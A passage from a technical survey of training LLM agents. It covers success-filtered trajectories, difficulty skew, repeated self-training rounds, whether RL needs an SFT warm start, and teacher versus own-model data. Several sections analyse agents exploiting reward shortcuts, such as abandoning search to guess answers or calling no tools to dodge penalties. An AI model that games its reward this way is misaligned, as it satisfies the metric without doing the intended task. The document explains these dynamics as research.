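Keeping one success per task raises the middle task's share of the training data a lot, but raises the hardest task's share much less because that task usually has no success to keep. Equalizing the shares would require more attempts at the hardest task, which takes about 50 attempts on average to produce one success.

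Keeping only correct answers also skews mathematics data toward easier questions. In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined part of MetaMathQA, a public training set of correct GPT-3.5 answers to competition questions. The hardest of five difficulty levels had the most original questions, but 51.1% of them had no correct answer in the filtered set, and the level supplied only 10.5% of the answers.

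The concentration can be more extreme for agents. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran Qwen2.5-Coder-7B 30 times on each of 230 relatively easy bug-fixing tasks. The 6,900 attempts produced 172 successes, all from 36 tasks. The numbers of successes that remained when each task was limited to one, two or three imply that 20 tasks supplied 150 of the 172.

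Even a much stronger model leaves many tasks unsolved. In *FailForge*, Lv, E and colleagues (2026) had Kimi K2.6 attempt 2,401 tasks from the full SWE-Gym collection five times each. It never solved 832 of them (35%), so those tasks contributed nothing to the training set.

An excess of easy tasks can also change which habits appear in the training data. *ClawLoop* (2026) compares two successful runs from its own training pool. The agent spent six of 15 turns checking its output on the harder task, for instance by independently recomputing totals, and one of six turns on the easier task. Two runs are only an illustration, but if the pattern is general, a training set of mostly easy tasks will contain little careful checking. The survey *Terminal Agents* reports that for one system, TerminalLego, trajectories in which the agent inspected, acted and then verified made better training data than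 the teacher's success alone would predict.

### Long runs and recoveries

Long trajectories are less likely to pass the filter because they offer more chances to fail. If each turn has a 2% risk of a fatal mistake, 67% of 20-turn runs succeed, compared with 30% of 60-turn runs and 13% of 100-turn runs.

In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) had two stronger models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, attempt bug-fixing tasks from four public collections. The success rate fell as the number of turns rose, and most successes took 20 to 60 turns. Part of the decline must come from the tasks, since hard bugs take longer and are solved less often. Song and colleagues then removed successes of more than 100 turns or 80,000 tokens, about 5% of the total, because these could exhaust the GPUs' memory.

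Keeping only successes can remove very short runs as well as very long ones. In another experiment, Pan and colleagues collected 491 successes and 5,557 failures from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Successes averaged 39.9 messages and failures 39.2, but the failures varied more in length. A quarter of them ended within nine messages and a tenth ran to 100 or more, while half of the successes fell between 25 and 48.

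An agent fine-tuned on short examples can still take many turns. After Song and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on their filtered set, it averaged 94 turns per task on SWE-bench Verified, far more than most of its training examples contained. RL lengthened its runs further, and the most common length became 120 to 140 turns.

Successful runs contain some recoveries from error, but fewer than the agent needs to practise. If an agent makes a serious mistake in 30% of its runs, and succeeds in 20% of those runs and 80% of the others, recoveries make up about 10% of the kept data. Mistakes that the agent never recovers from are missing, so the trained model has no example of what to do after one. *Cowork-Gym* (2026), a system that generates office tasks for agents, explicitly allows tool errors in its training trajectories if the agent recovers and reaches a verified result. When its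 developers select the most useful trajectories, they compare each one only with others of similar length, which limits how much selection shifts the lengths in the data.

Other selection rules make recoveries even rarer. When Pan and colleagues capped the number of successes per task, they preferred those with the fewest turns. *EvoCUA* (2026), an agent that operates a computer through its screen, uses a judging model to mask redundant steps. For impossible tasks, it deletes all the intermediate actions and keeps only the reasoning and the final declaration of failure. The model then learns to give up on these tasks without seeing the attempts that might have shown they were impossible.

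An outcome filter discards every step of a failed run, including many useful ones. Slinko and colleagues' critic labelled 93.0% of the steps in failed coding runs as productive, compared with 95.9% in successful runs. The true figure for failed runs is probably lower, because the critic missed most of the harmful steps that people found. The researchers also reviewed 20 trajectories by hand and classed up to 24% of the steps in failed runs as mistakes, which still leaves about three-quarters of the steps sound.

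Fine-tuning on successes alone can still reduce unwanted behavior. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B got stuck repeating an action on 39.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks before training on the 491 successes and on 21.0% afterwards. The 32B version improved less, from 29.4% to 23.8%.

### Repeated rounds

In an idealised case where the environment is predictable and the model learns $q$ exactly, every new attempt succeeds, so a second round of filtering removes nothing. Further narrowing within a task happens only when conditions depart from this ideal, for example when the sample is small.

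Suppose that engineers keep $n$ successes per task in each round, and that the model learns to use each strategy exactly as often as they do. Let $D$ be the chance that two random successes on the task use different strategies. Sampling error then reduces it on average to

$$\mathbb{E}[D_{\text{next}}] = \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)D.$$

With 20 successes per round, $D$ falls by about 40% over ten rounds, while with only one it falls to zero in the first round. The formula probably overstates the loss, because real models don't copy their data this exactly, and what they learn on other tasks can help them retain a strategy missing from the data. But it shows that keeping one success per task, which balances the tasks, reduces variety within each one. It doesn't show whether this loss harms exploration in RL.

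How often hard tasks enter the training data depends on how much training on easier ones helps. A task with a 2% success rate has an 82% chance of producing no successes in a round of ten attempts. If that rate never changes, there is a 36% chance that the task will still be missing after five rounds. Training on other tasks might lower the rate or raise it. At 10%, the task would appear in 65% of rounds. *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (2025) describes environments where training on other tasks helps so little that the hardest subtasks never enter the training data. It proposes searching a stronger model's failed runs for useful actions on those subtasks.

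*Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (Ding, Xi and colleagues, 2024) studied repeated rounds of self-improvement on mathematics questions with four open-weight models. "Tail narrowing" means that rare solutions, especially to hard questions, gradually disappear from the data. Most of the improvement came in the first round, and progress stopped after the third. With only one or two attempts per question, three of the models performed worse than they did after ordinary fine-tuning on the original solutions.

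Ding and colleagues found that the models' own data was easier, shorter and more predictable than the original set. The differences in length and predictability are weak evidence about filtering, because the original set's reference solutions came from another source and language models tend to find model-written text predictable anyway. The researchers got stronger evidence by adding a reference solution for every question that had no correct sample, which raised scores for all the models. Missing hard questions were therefore part of the problem, although the added solutions also introduced reasoning that the models hadn't produced.

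The variety of correct answers can also fall. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *B-STaR*, trained Mistral-7B on its own correct answers for nine rounds, making 32 attempts per question in each round. The proportion of distinct equations in those answers fell sharply. The chance of finding several different correct answers in a batch of attempts rose at first, then declined. By the end, the chance of finding at least one correct answer was close to that of a model fine-tuned only on the original solutions. Variety held up when the filter also used a second model's scores for individual steps.

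Zeng and colleagues continued training the latest model in each round, while Ding and colleagues restarted from the original model and trained it on the newest data. Gains diminished in both cases, which suggests that restarting is not enough to prevent a plateau.

Agents have also gained little from extra rounds. On SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of 300 bugs, Pan and colleagues' 7B model rose from 7.0% to 9.0% and then 10.0%, while their 32B model rose from 19.0% to 19.7% and stayed there. When they retrained the 32B model in a different agent program on 868 of its own successes and the 491 from stronger models, it scored 8.7%, compared with 15.3% when trained on the 491 alone. They did not establish why. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve At Web Agent Tasks* (2024) reports no improvement from a second round. That paper's trained agents gained some abilities but lost others, and one mixture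 of training data left the agent with fewer than half of the original model's capabilities.

### Correcting the balance

The simplest correction is a cap on successes per task. Pan and colleagues found that a cap of two scored higher than no cap by only about one bug out of 300. A cap of three scored lower than either, at 7.7%, which suggests that the differences are mostly noise. *Vela* (2026) still uses a cap, keeping at most one trajectory per task from each model that generates data. It keeps a trajectory only if the task is of medium difficulty, with an average score between 0.2 and 0.8 over four preliminary attempts, and the trajectory beats that average.

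There is stronger evidence for removing the easiest tasks. Song and colleagues dropped tasks that the stronger models always solved or never solved. Only dropping the always-solved tasks changed the training data, because the never-solved tasks had no successes to keep. In one collection, R2E-Gym, this filter and the earlier format and length checks together cut the number of successes from 18,398 to 2,462.

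The alternative is to make more attempts at hard tasks. Tong and colleagues built two datasets of about 590,000 examples each by sampling answers from DeepSeekMath-7B-RL. For one, they sampled until each question had 40 correct answers. For the other, they sampled until the number of correct answers was proportional to the question's failure rate, with up to 192 for the hardest questions. They compared each dataset with one of the same size from ordinary filtering. *EvoCUA* does something similar on computer tasks, stopping early on those the agent solves reliably and making more attempts at borderline ones.

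Some tasks still yield no successful attempts. For the 832 tasks that Kimi K2.6 had failed, Lv and colleagues had the same model study its failures alongside the correct fix and write a general procedure, such as checking every place that uses a renamed function. Another model rejected procedures that gave away the fix. Kimi K2.6 then tried each task five more times with the procedure in its prompt and solved over 26% of them. Lv and colleagues removed the procedure before training the student. Such guidance changes $P(\tau)$, so it can produce successes that filtering the original attempts could not.

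| Correction | Trained model | Benchmark | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most two successes per task (Pan and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | SWE-bench Lite | 9.3% | 9.7% |
| No always-solved tasks (Song and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | SWE-bench Verified | 54.2% | 57.8% |
| Five more attempts at unsolved tasks (Lv and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-4B | SWE-bench Verified | 59.6% | 63.0% |
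| Five guided attempts at unsolved tasks (Lv and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-4B | SWE-bench Verified | 59.6% | 66.2% |
| Equal numbers of correct answers (Tong and colleagues) | Llama3-8B | Six mathematics tests | 35.2% | 38.7% |
| More correct answers for harder questions (Tong and colleagues) | Llama3-8B | Six mathematics tests | 35.2% | 39.7% |

These scores come from fine-tuning alone. The model trained on its own attempts only in the first row. Lv and colleagues argue that persistent failures reflect missing skills rather than bad luck in sampling, but just doubling the number of attempts produced about half of their improvement. They also tried hints specific to each bug, which recovered more tasks than the general procedures but led to a lower score, 63.8%. Adding solved tasks therefore isn't enough if the solutions depend on information the student won't have.

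Balancing helps less when the model already knows the material. In Tong and colleagues' experiments, the average gain for DeepSeekMath-7B and Llama3-70B was only about one point. Balancing can also take a lot of computing. Getting the intended number of answers for more than 95% of the questions took around 150 million samples and 160 days on one A100 GPU. Merely making sure that each hard question had at least one correct answer barely improved scores on hard tests.

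Extra sampling also collects more false successes. Suppose a verifier wrongly passes 1% of bad attempts. If the agent truly solves a task 80% of the time, only 0.25% of the kept trajectories are wrong, but if it solves the task 2% of the time, about a third are wrong. Hard tasks therefore need a more accurate verifier than easy ones.

In *EmbodiedMind*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) choose problems for fine-tuning and RL by difficulty. Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model they train for robotics, answers each problem several times. They call a problem easy if every answer is right, hard if every answer is wrong, and uncertain otherwise. Fine-tuning uses the uncertain problems and a limited share of the easy ones, and RL uses the uncertain and hard ones. This fine-tuning set gave an average score of 68.72% across four groups of tests, against 66.55% for a random selection. The paper doesn't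 make clear whether the model trained on its own correct answers or on the datasets' reference answers.

Wang and colleagues left out hard problems, meaning those with no success in a handful of attempts. This doesn't necessarily contradict Tong and colleagues, who gave hard problems extra weight but sampled some questions thousands of times. A problem can't contribute to rejection-sampling fine-tuning unless at least one sampled answer is correct.

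During RL, Wang and colleagues keep a separate queue for each type of problem and adjust how many they draw from it. GRPO learns only from problems that get both right and wrong answers, so if the next round needs 100 such problems of one type and only a quarter have recently qualified, it draws 400. Hard problems return to the queue for a limited number of retries. With this scheme, the average rose to 69.89%, compared with 68.04% for DAPO, which doesn't balance the types. Over the rounds, the uncertain share fell from 32% to 10%, while the easy share rose from 57% to 76%. The hard share rose from 10% to 14%, perhaps because unsolved problems kept returning to the queue. Wang and colleagues report no RL run from the randomly selected fine-tuning set, and Song and colleagues report none from their unfiltered one, so neither experiment measures whether balancing the warm start improves the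 RL that follows.

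## Does reinforcement learning for agents need the warm start?

RL without a warm start trains some agents well and fails with others, depending largely on the original model's first rollouts. Some of those rollouts have to succeed in ways worth reinforcing. A warm start can make that happen, but so can easier tasks or a better reward. In one comparison, the agent trained without a warm start did slightly better than the one trained with it.

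### The arithmetic of rare success

With a reward of 0 or 1, GRPO learns only from groups that contain both successes and failures. If the policy solves a task with probability $p$, a group of $G$ rollouts contains both outcomes with probability

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

For groups of ten, the formula gives these figures.

| Success rate on the task | 0.1% | 1% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
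| Groups with both outcomes | 1% | 10% | 89% | 99.8% | 40% |

A warm start that raises the success rate on a task from 1% to 20% makes useful groups about nine times as common. If it raises the rate to 95%, 60% of the groups are useless, although engineers can then switch to harder tasks.

The formula applies to one task at a time, so using it with a benchmark's average success rate can be misleading. Suppose a policy succeeds in 6% of its attempts overall. If every task is equally hard for it, 46% of groups are useful, but if it always solves 6% of the tasks and never solves the others, no groups are useful.

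Rare successes still have a strong effect. In a group of $G$ attempts with $k$ successes, GRPO gives each success a score of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each failure a score of $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. A lone success among ten attempts scores +3, and each of the nine failures scores −1/3. The successes' scores add up to 3 in that group and to 5 in an evenly split one. A low success rate therefore makes useful groups much rarer but only somewhat weaker. However, if the lone success was a lucky guess, GRPO reinforces that guess more strongly than any success in a group with more successes.

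Larger groups don't reduce the number of rollouts needed for each useful group. At a success rate $p$ of 0.1%, about 1% of groups of ten are useful, or one per 1,000 rollouts. Groups of 100 are useful 9.5% of the time, or about once per 1,050 rollouts. Either way, the policy needs roughly $1/p$ attempts. That takes a lot of compute when each attempt runs for dozens of turns, but direct RL is impossible only if $p$ is zero on every task.

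A low starting rate also delays learning. In a simple model where training adjusts only the log-odds of success, and where successes are rare, each update raises the log-odds in proportion to $p$. The success rate then grows as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} \approx c\,p^2,$$

where $c$ depends on the learning rate and the group size. Going from $p_0$ to $p_1$ takes a time of $(1/p_0 - 1/p_1)/c$. Climbing from 0.1% to 5% takes 12 times as long as climbing from 1% to 5%. Real agents can do better than this because practice on easy tasks helps with hard ones. But the model shows why a direct run can look flat for a long time before it improves, and why a short experiment can't always tell slow learning from none.

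### When direct RL fails

The clearest failure of RL without a warm start is in *WEBAGENT-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-3B to carry out tasks on working copies of a forum, a shop, a map service and other websites. Rules check the final state of the site and give a reward of 1 or 0. The original model completed 6.1% of the 165 test tasks, and direct RL on 647 other tasks made it slightly worse. SFT of the original model on 9,460 public expert demonstrations raised the score to 20.0%, and RL then raised it to 33.9%.

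Wei and colleagues suggest that the original model knew too little about web tasks. It often wrote incomplete or malformed actions, such as a command without a required argument, so it rarely earned a reward. The rarity of rewards may not be the full explanation. If the model also succeeded in 6.1% of its attempts at the training tasks, ten attempts at each would have produced almost 400 successes. But those successes may have come from the same few easy tasks, in which case most groups would still have been useless.

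Formatting faults are especially costly over many turns. Suppose each action is valid with probability $v$, any invalid action ends the attempt, and the agent succeeds in a fraction $s$ of the attempts with no invalid action. Over $T$ turns its success rate is

$$p = v^T s.$$

With $T = 20$ and $s = 20\%$, raising $v$ from 90% to 99% raises the success rate from 2.4% to 16%. The share of useful groups of ten rises from 22% to 83%, although the agent has become no better at the task itself. In many environments an invalid command does less harm, because the agent gets an error message and can try again. Even so, the example shows how a short stage of SFT that teaches only valid commands could make RL possible.

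Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, also attribute a failure of direct RL to invalid tool calls. They wanted agents to avoid tools with more authority than a task needs, such as an administrator's override for a routine update. In their simulated environment, each task comes with three ordinary tools and three powerful ones, any of which can do the job. An ordinary tool returns a temporary error on the first call and works on the second, so the agent has to learn to retry.

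When GRPO was run directly on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the reward quickly fell to about zero and stayed there. The same model was then fine-tuned on 1,994 trajectories generated by the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. These trajectories showed how to compare tools and when to retry. RL from the fine-tuned model raised the reward steadily until it was close to the maximum.

Sparse reward doesn't fully explain this result, because the reward had four main levels. An agent earned 1 for completing the task with ordinary tools, 0.3 for trying all the ordinary tools before using a powerful one, −1 for using a powerful tool too early, and 0.1 for anything else. Smaller adjustments discouraged long responses and inefficient interaction. An agent that called no tools would earn 0.1 before those adjustments. A policy that often called powerful tools too early could therefore improve its reward by calling no tools,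 and its average would settle near zero. Yang and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits the reward curve as well as theirs does. Their demonstrations taught both valid calls and the preferred choice of tools, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

In *Internalizing the Future* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the agent could call tools at first but stopped doing so during RL. The model, Youtu-LLM-2B-Base, answered questions by searching Wikipedia. It had already been trained on 200 billion tokens of agent trajectories, including 60 billion from web research. Despite this training, it averaged 23.3% on seven sets of questions after RL alone. SFT alone, on about 4,000 search trajectories, gave 38.2%, and SFT followed by RL gave 46.1%.

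Late in the direct run, the agent stopped searching and answered in a single turn, so the 23.3% success rate is roughly what the model could achieve from memory. At that rate, 73% of groups of five, the size used here, would contain both successes and failures if the questions were equally hard, so mixed groups were not scarce. RL had plenty of successes to reinforce, but they came from answering without searching.

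A small model shows how this can happen. Let the agent search with probability $x$. It succeeds with probability $s$ when it searches and $g$ when it guesses, so its expected reward is

$$J = xs + (1-x)g.$$

If $z$ is the log-odds of searching, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z} = x(1-x)(s-g).$$

RL makes searching less likely whenever its success rate, $s$, is below the success rate of guessing, $g$. Suppose the agent's searches succeed 15% of the time at first and would succeed 45% of the time with practice, while its guesses succeed 20% of the time. RL could improve the searches before the agent stops searching, but each update that favours guessing leaves fewer searches to learn from. A warm start avoids this problem if it makes searching more successful than guessing from the start of RL.

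The reward in *Internalizing the Future* may have made the problem worse. It gives 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 0.01 for an invalid action, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each group, so even this small penalty can have a large effect. If all five answers in a group are wrong and one rollout includes an invalid tool call, that rollout scores −2 and the other four score +0.5, the same as in a group with one failure and four successes. On questions the agent always gets wrong, the easiest way to avoid the penalty is not to call the tool. No experiment tested this explanation by removing the penalty.

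### When direct RL works but finishes behind

On harder search tasks, direct RL has improved agents but has not made them as persistent as warm-started agents. *InfoAgent* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-14B to answer questions that can take dozens of searches. OpenAI's o3 generated 14,000 successful trajectories for the warm start. The runs with and without the warm start both used GRPO, with groups of eight and a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

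| Benchmark | Original model | Direct RL | Warm start, then RL | Tool calls per question, direct and warm-started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 1.0% | 3.0% | 10.0% | 9.7 and 33.5 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 10.4% | 15.8% | 18.7% | 8.2 and 20.4 |
| Xbench-DS | 20.0% | 33.3% | 35.3% | 6.8 and 16.5 |

The warm start more than tripled the final score on BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find facts that are very hard to find. It added only two points on Xbench-DS, and direct RL scored higher there than SFT alone (33.3% against 28.0%). The finished InfoAgent scored higher than either run on these two benchmarks and on BrowseComp-ZH, the Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp. The comparison therefore probably used different settings, and the gains over the original model are approximate.

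This looks more like a failure of skill than of format. The directly trained agent learned to call its tools more often but kept repeating the same queries, while the warm-started agent repeated itself less and less during RL. The o3 trajectories averaged about 20 tool calls, so they contained many examples of how to change direction after an unhelpful search. Without those examples, the directly trained agent had to learn this during RL, starting from a model that usually stopped early.

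The choice of training questions also favoured the warm start. The fine-tuned model attempted each question four times, and *InfoAgent* kept for RL only those that it answered correctly between 25% and 75% of the time. At those success rates, at least 90% of groups of eight attempts include both correct and incorrect answers, which makes them useful for training. Many of the same questions would probably have been much harder for the original model. If it answered one correctly 2% of the time, only 15% of its groups would have been useful. The test would have been fairer if the questions had been chosen to suit each model's ability.

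In *WebSailor*, Li, Zhang and Yin (2025) found a similar pattern with a larger model and a smaller warm start. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on just over 2,000 trajectories from stronger open-weight reasoning models. They kept only those that ended in a correct answer, took more than five tool calls and fitted within 32,000 tokens. Another model had rewritten the reasoning to shorten it.

Direct RL raised pass@1 by more than RL did after the warm start, but it started and finished lower. The gap in final scores was widest on BrowseComp. The direct agent made more tool calls as training went on, but still far fewer than the warm-started agent. Li and colleagues conclude that an agent can hardly acquire complex search strategies through its own exploration. That goes further than their evidence, because RL lasted only 50 steps. They describe the scores as converged, but the direct agent's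 tool use was still rising, so it may have needed more training.

WebSailor's method of filling batches could also have slowed the direct run. Like DAPO, WebSailor drops groups whose attempts all succeed or all fail, but it fills their places with copies of the remaining groups. This makes RL two to three times faster than sampling new questions, because training doesn't have to wait for more searches. But if only a tenth of the groups survive, each one fills ten places on average. A model with few successes would then train on the same few questions repeatedly within each update, while a warm-started model would train on a wider variety.

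InfoFlow also did worse without the warm start. That step fine-tuned a 7B model on the model's own successes, so learning a teacher's search habits can't be the only reason fine-tuning helps.

### When the warm start adds nothing

The most informative opposing result comes from *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026), which introduces an agent called FactAgent. At each turn, FactAgent can search, save facts from the latest results, or answer. It must write each action as a single object in JSON, a structured text format that software can read. On later turns, the agent sees only the question, its saved facts and the latest search results.

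The original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated the trajectories for its own warm start. The researchers kept 600 that had a correct answer, included at least one valid fact-saving step and followed the JSON format exactly. They fine-tuned the model on this set for two passes, or about 19 updates. They then ran the same RL from the original model and from the fine-tuned one, using groups of six.

| | Before RL | After RL |
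|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.9% | 51.2% |
| After the warm start | 32.3% | 49.5% |

Scores are the percentage of 51,713 questions answered with an exact match. RL added slightly more after the warm start (17.2 points against 16.3), but not enough to make up for the drop caused by fine-tuning. The warm-started agent scored marginally higher on two of the seven question sets, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and lower on the rest. The paper's main text calls the final results "comparable", but its appendix describes the warm-started agent as underperforming. "Comparable" is the safer description, because the gap is only 1.7 points and there were no repeated runs.

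The warm start did make training more reliable. Direct RL sometimes collapsed partway through, and the model then wrote garbled JSON that the software couldn't execute. This never happened after the warm start. The paper doesn't report how many runs collapsed, which matters to anyone deciding whether to skip the warm start. If one direct run in five collapses, engineers need 1.25 runs on average to get a good one. They might accept that for a better final score, but not if each run takes weeks.

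A lower learning rate in RL might have prevented the collapses and kept FactAgent's JSON intact without any fine-tuning, but the paper reports no such test. FactAgent's rate was $10^{-5}$, ten times the rate in *InfoAgent*, *Internalizing the Future* and the study of tool privileges. The collapses also came after the agent had learned to act in the required format, so they didn't happen because the original model couldn't produce it.

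FactAgent's reward also gave direct RL more help than most agents get. It estimates how useful each saved fact is from the rollouts that contain it. If a fact appears in $N$ rollouts of a group and $S$ of them succeed, its value is

$$V = \frac{S + 0.5}{N + 1} - \bar{R},$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the group's success rate. Suppose two of six rollouts succeed, and both of them found a certain fact, along with one rollout that failed. The fact's value is $2.5/4 - 2/6$, or about +0.29, and the agent earns a reward for the search that led to it and for the step that saved it.

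The formula also gives a signal when every rollout fails. A fact that appears in one of six failed rollouts has a value of $0.5/2 - 0$, or +0.25, so the agent gets some reward for searching and saving facts before it has ever answered the question correctly. Removing this part of the reward lowered the final score of direct RL from 51.2% to 40.5%. Both runs in the warm-start comparison included it, so the comparison's result may not apply to agents that are rewarded only for their final answer.

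Other projects have done well without a warm start, mostly on tasks with short or familiar outputs. In *ToolRL* (2025), Qian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to choose functions and fill in their arguments. Applying GRPO directly to the instruction-tuned models produced higher scores than applying it after a small stage of SFT. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (2025), on similar tasks, found no advantage in fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning before RL. In both cases the reward compared individual function calls with a reference answer, so the model could get feedback on a call without first completing a long task. *ToolRL* also gave partial credit for a correct function name or argument.

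*Jigsaw-R1* (2025) reports that SFT can hinder later RL, but its vision-language models solved picture puzzles in a single response. That makes it weak evidence about agents, whose early mistakes affect everything they see afterwards.

Search-R1 started from both base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5. The instruction-tuned models learned faster at first, but with longer training the base models reached similar training rewards. General instruction tuning is a head start similar to a warm start, although it doesn't train the model on successful searches.

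Direct RL can also work on long coding tasks. In 2025, Agentica and Together AI released DeepSWE, a version of Qwen3-32B trained on bug fixing with RL alone. It fixed about 42% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. But Qwen3-32B's developers had already trained it with SFT and RL, so the result supports skipping further SFT only for models with similar prior training.

### What separates the successes from the failures

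The table collects the comparisons of RL with and without a warm start. "Before" is the original model's score with no training.

| Study | Model and task | Source of the trajectories | Before | RL alone | Warm start, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, websites | 9,460 expert demonstrations | 6.1% | Slightly under 6.1% | 33.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues (*InfoAgent*) | Qwen3-14B, BrowseComp | 14,000 from o3 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 10.0% |
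| Zhang and colleagues (*InfoAgent*) | Qwen3-14B, Xbench-DS | The same 14,000 | 20.0% | 33.3% | 35.3% |
| Li and colleagues (*WebSailor*) | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, web search | Just over 2,000 from stronger models | – | Lower | Higher |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, choice of tools | 1,994 from Qwen3.5-397B | – | Reward near zero | Reward near its maximum |
| Zhang and colleagues (*Internalizing the Future*) | Youtu-LLM-2B-Base, Wikipedia search | About 4,000 selected trajectories | – | 23.3% | 46.1% |
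| *Dense Process Supervision* | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Wikipedia search | 600 of the model's own | 34.9% | 51.2% | 49.5% |

The original model's success rate explains part of the pattern. Direct RL failed for Wei and colleagues' 3B model, which started at 6.1%, but worked for the 3B version of FactAgent, which started at 25.7% and reached 45.4%. *InfoAgent* offers a closer comparison because it tested the same two trained models on all three benchmarks. The warm start made the most difference where the original model scored 1.0% and the least where it scored 20.0%. But the warm-started agent also made the most tool calls on the hardest benchmark, so task length could be responsible instead of the starting score.

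A decent success rate isn't enough if RL can raise the reward more easily through a shortcut. FactAgent and the agent in *Internalizing the Future* worked on the same seven sets of questions, with the same kind of retriever and an old copy of Wikipedia. FactAgent learned to search by direct RL, while the other agent stopped searching. FactAgent's reward ruled out this shortcut because a correct answer received no reward if the agent had not saved any facts. In *Internalizing the Future*, a correct guess received the full reward.

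The agents also started from different models: FactAgent from instruction-tuned models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the other agent from a base model of 2 billion. Running direct RL on the 2B model with a reward that requires a search would show how much the shortcut mattered. If the agent kept searching and caught up with the warm-started one, the warm start would have been making up for a faulty reward.

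The strictness of the format explains less of the results. FactAgent's rules were among the strictest, yet the original 7B model followed them well enough to answer over a third of the questions. How often a model's actions are valid before RL begins matters more, and this depends on the model and the prompt as well as the rules. Engineers can measure it with a few hundred rollouts. If most failures come from invalid actions, they can try adding a worked example to the prompt, or using software that prevents invalid output, before collecting a set of trajectories. If the actions are valid but the agent gives up early or repeats itself, the model lacks a skill, and those fixes are unlikely to help much.

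None of these comparisons includes a measure of how much results vary between repeated runs. Such variation is unlikely to explain the gap of more than 45 tasks out of 165 between Wei and colleagues' two agents, or an agent that stops searching altogether, but it could explain the differences of 1.7 points for FactAgent and two points for InfoAgent on Xbench-DS. Retraining alone changed Slinko and colleagues' scores by more than a point, and RL adds more randomness.

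The compared runs also differed in resources. The warm-started InfoAgent had 14,000 trajectories from o3, a much stronger model, in addition to the same RL as the run it was compared with. Its result shows that o3's trajectories helped, but not that a separate SFT stage was the best use of the money, which might instead have paid for many more rollouts or a set of easier questions to start on. FactAgent's comparison is more even, because its 600 kept trajectories probably took a few thousand attempts to produce, while RL used roughly 384,000 rollouts. A warm start of that size adds very little compute, so it could be worth including to guard against a collapse even if it doesn't improve the final score.

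## Should the successful trajectories come from the model itself or from a stronger one?

Neither source is reliably better. A stronger model can demonstrate skills that the model being trained (the student) lacks, but its successful trajectories include situations the student may never reach. The student's own successes match how it already behaves, but they may be rare and show only what it can already do. In the closest comparison that continued to RL, a small specialised model generated better training data than a large general one, although the small model was usually not the student either.

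### How far each source moves the student

If the student solves a task once in 1,000 attempts and a teacher solves it 60% of the time, getting one success takes on average about 1,000 student rollouts but fewer than two teacher rollouts. Teacher data is therefore most attractive for hard tasks that would otherwise drop out of the training set.

The drawback is that the student has much more to change. Imitating its own successes on this task moves its distribution by $-\ln p$, which is 6.9 nats. Imitating a teacher moves it by the difference between the two models at every token, added up over the whole trajectory. Leaving the success filter aside, this is

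$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,P_{\text{student}})=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P_{\text{teacher}}}\Big[\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid y_{<i})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid y_{<i})\big)\Big],$$

where the sum covers the tokens that the model writes. If the models differ by an average of 0.1 nats per token, a trajectory with 5,000 such tokens requires a change of 500 nats. Some of that is skill, but much of it is phrasing, layout and other habits that have no effect on success, and the SFT loss treats them all alike.

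### How small errors compound

Teacher trajectories also contain only the histories produced by the teacher's own actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why this matters more on long tasks. If a student errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the teacher visits, it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes when it acts alone for $T$ turns. A single wrong action can put the student in a situation the teacher never reached, for which its training prepared it poorly.

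As an example, take a student that errs 1% of the time while it is on the teacher's path and errs on every turn once it has left. The expected number of wrong turns is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(1-0.99^{t}\big).$$

| Turns | Wrong turns if errors don't spread | Wrong turns if the student never recovers | Upper bound, $T^2\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25 | 3.0 | 6.25 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
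| 100 | 1 | 37.2 | 100 |

Doubling the task's length from 50 to 100 turns more than triples the number of wrong turns. Real agents usually do better than this, because an agent that opens the wrong file can often open the right one next.

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The student acts, and the teacher supplies the action it would have taken in each situation the student reached. These examples are added to the training set, the student trains on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. In early rounds the teacher can take some of the turns itself, so that the student doesn't spend all its time in hopeless situations.

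After enough rounds, the student loses roughly $uT\epsilon$ more turns than the teacher on a task of $T$ turns, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate in situations that the student itself reaches and $u$ is the most turns that one wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over afterwards. If the teacher can repair any mistake within three turns and the error rate is still 1%, a 50-turn task loses about 1.5 turns instead of 10.9. If a mistake is irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file, $u$ can be as large as the number of turns left, and the advantage disappears.

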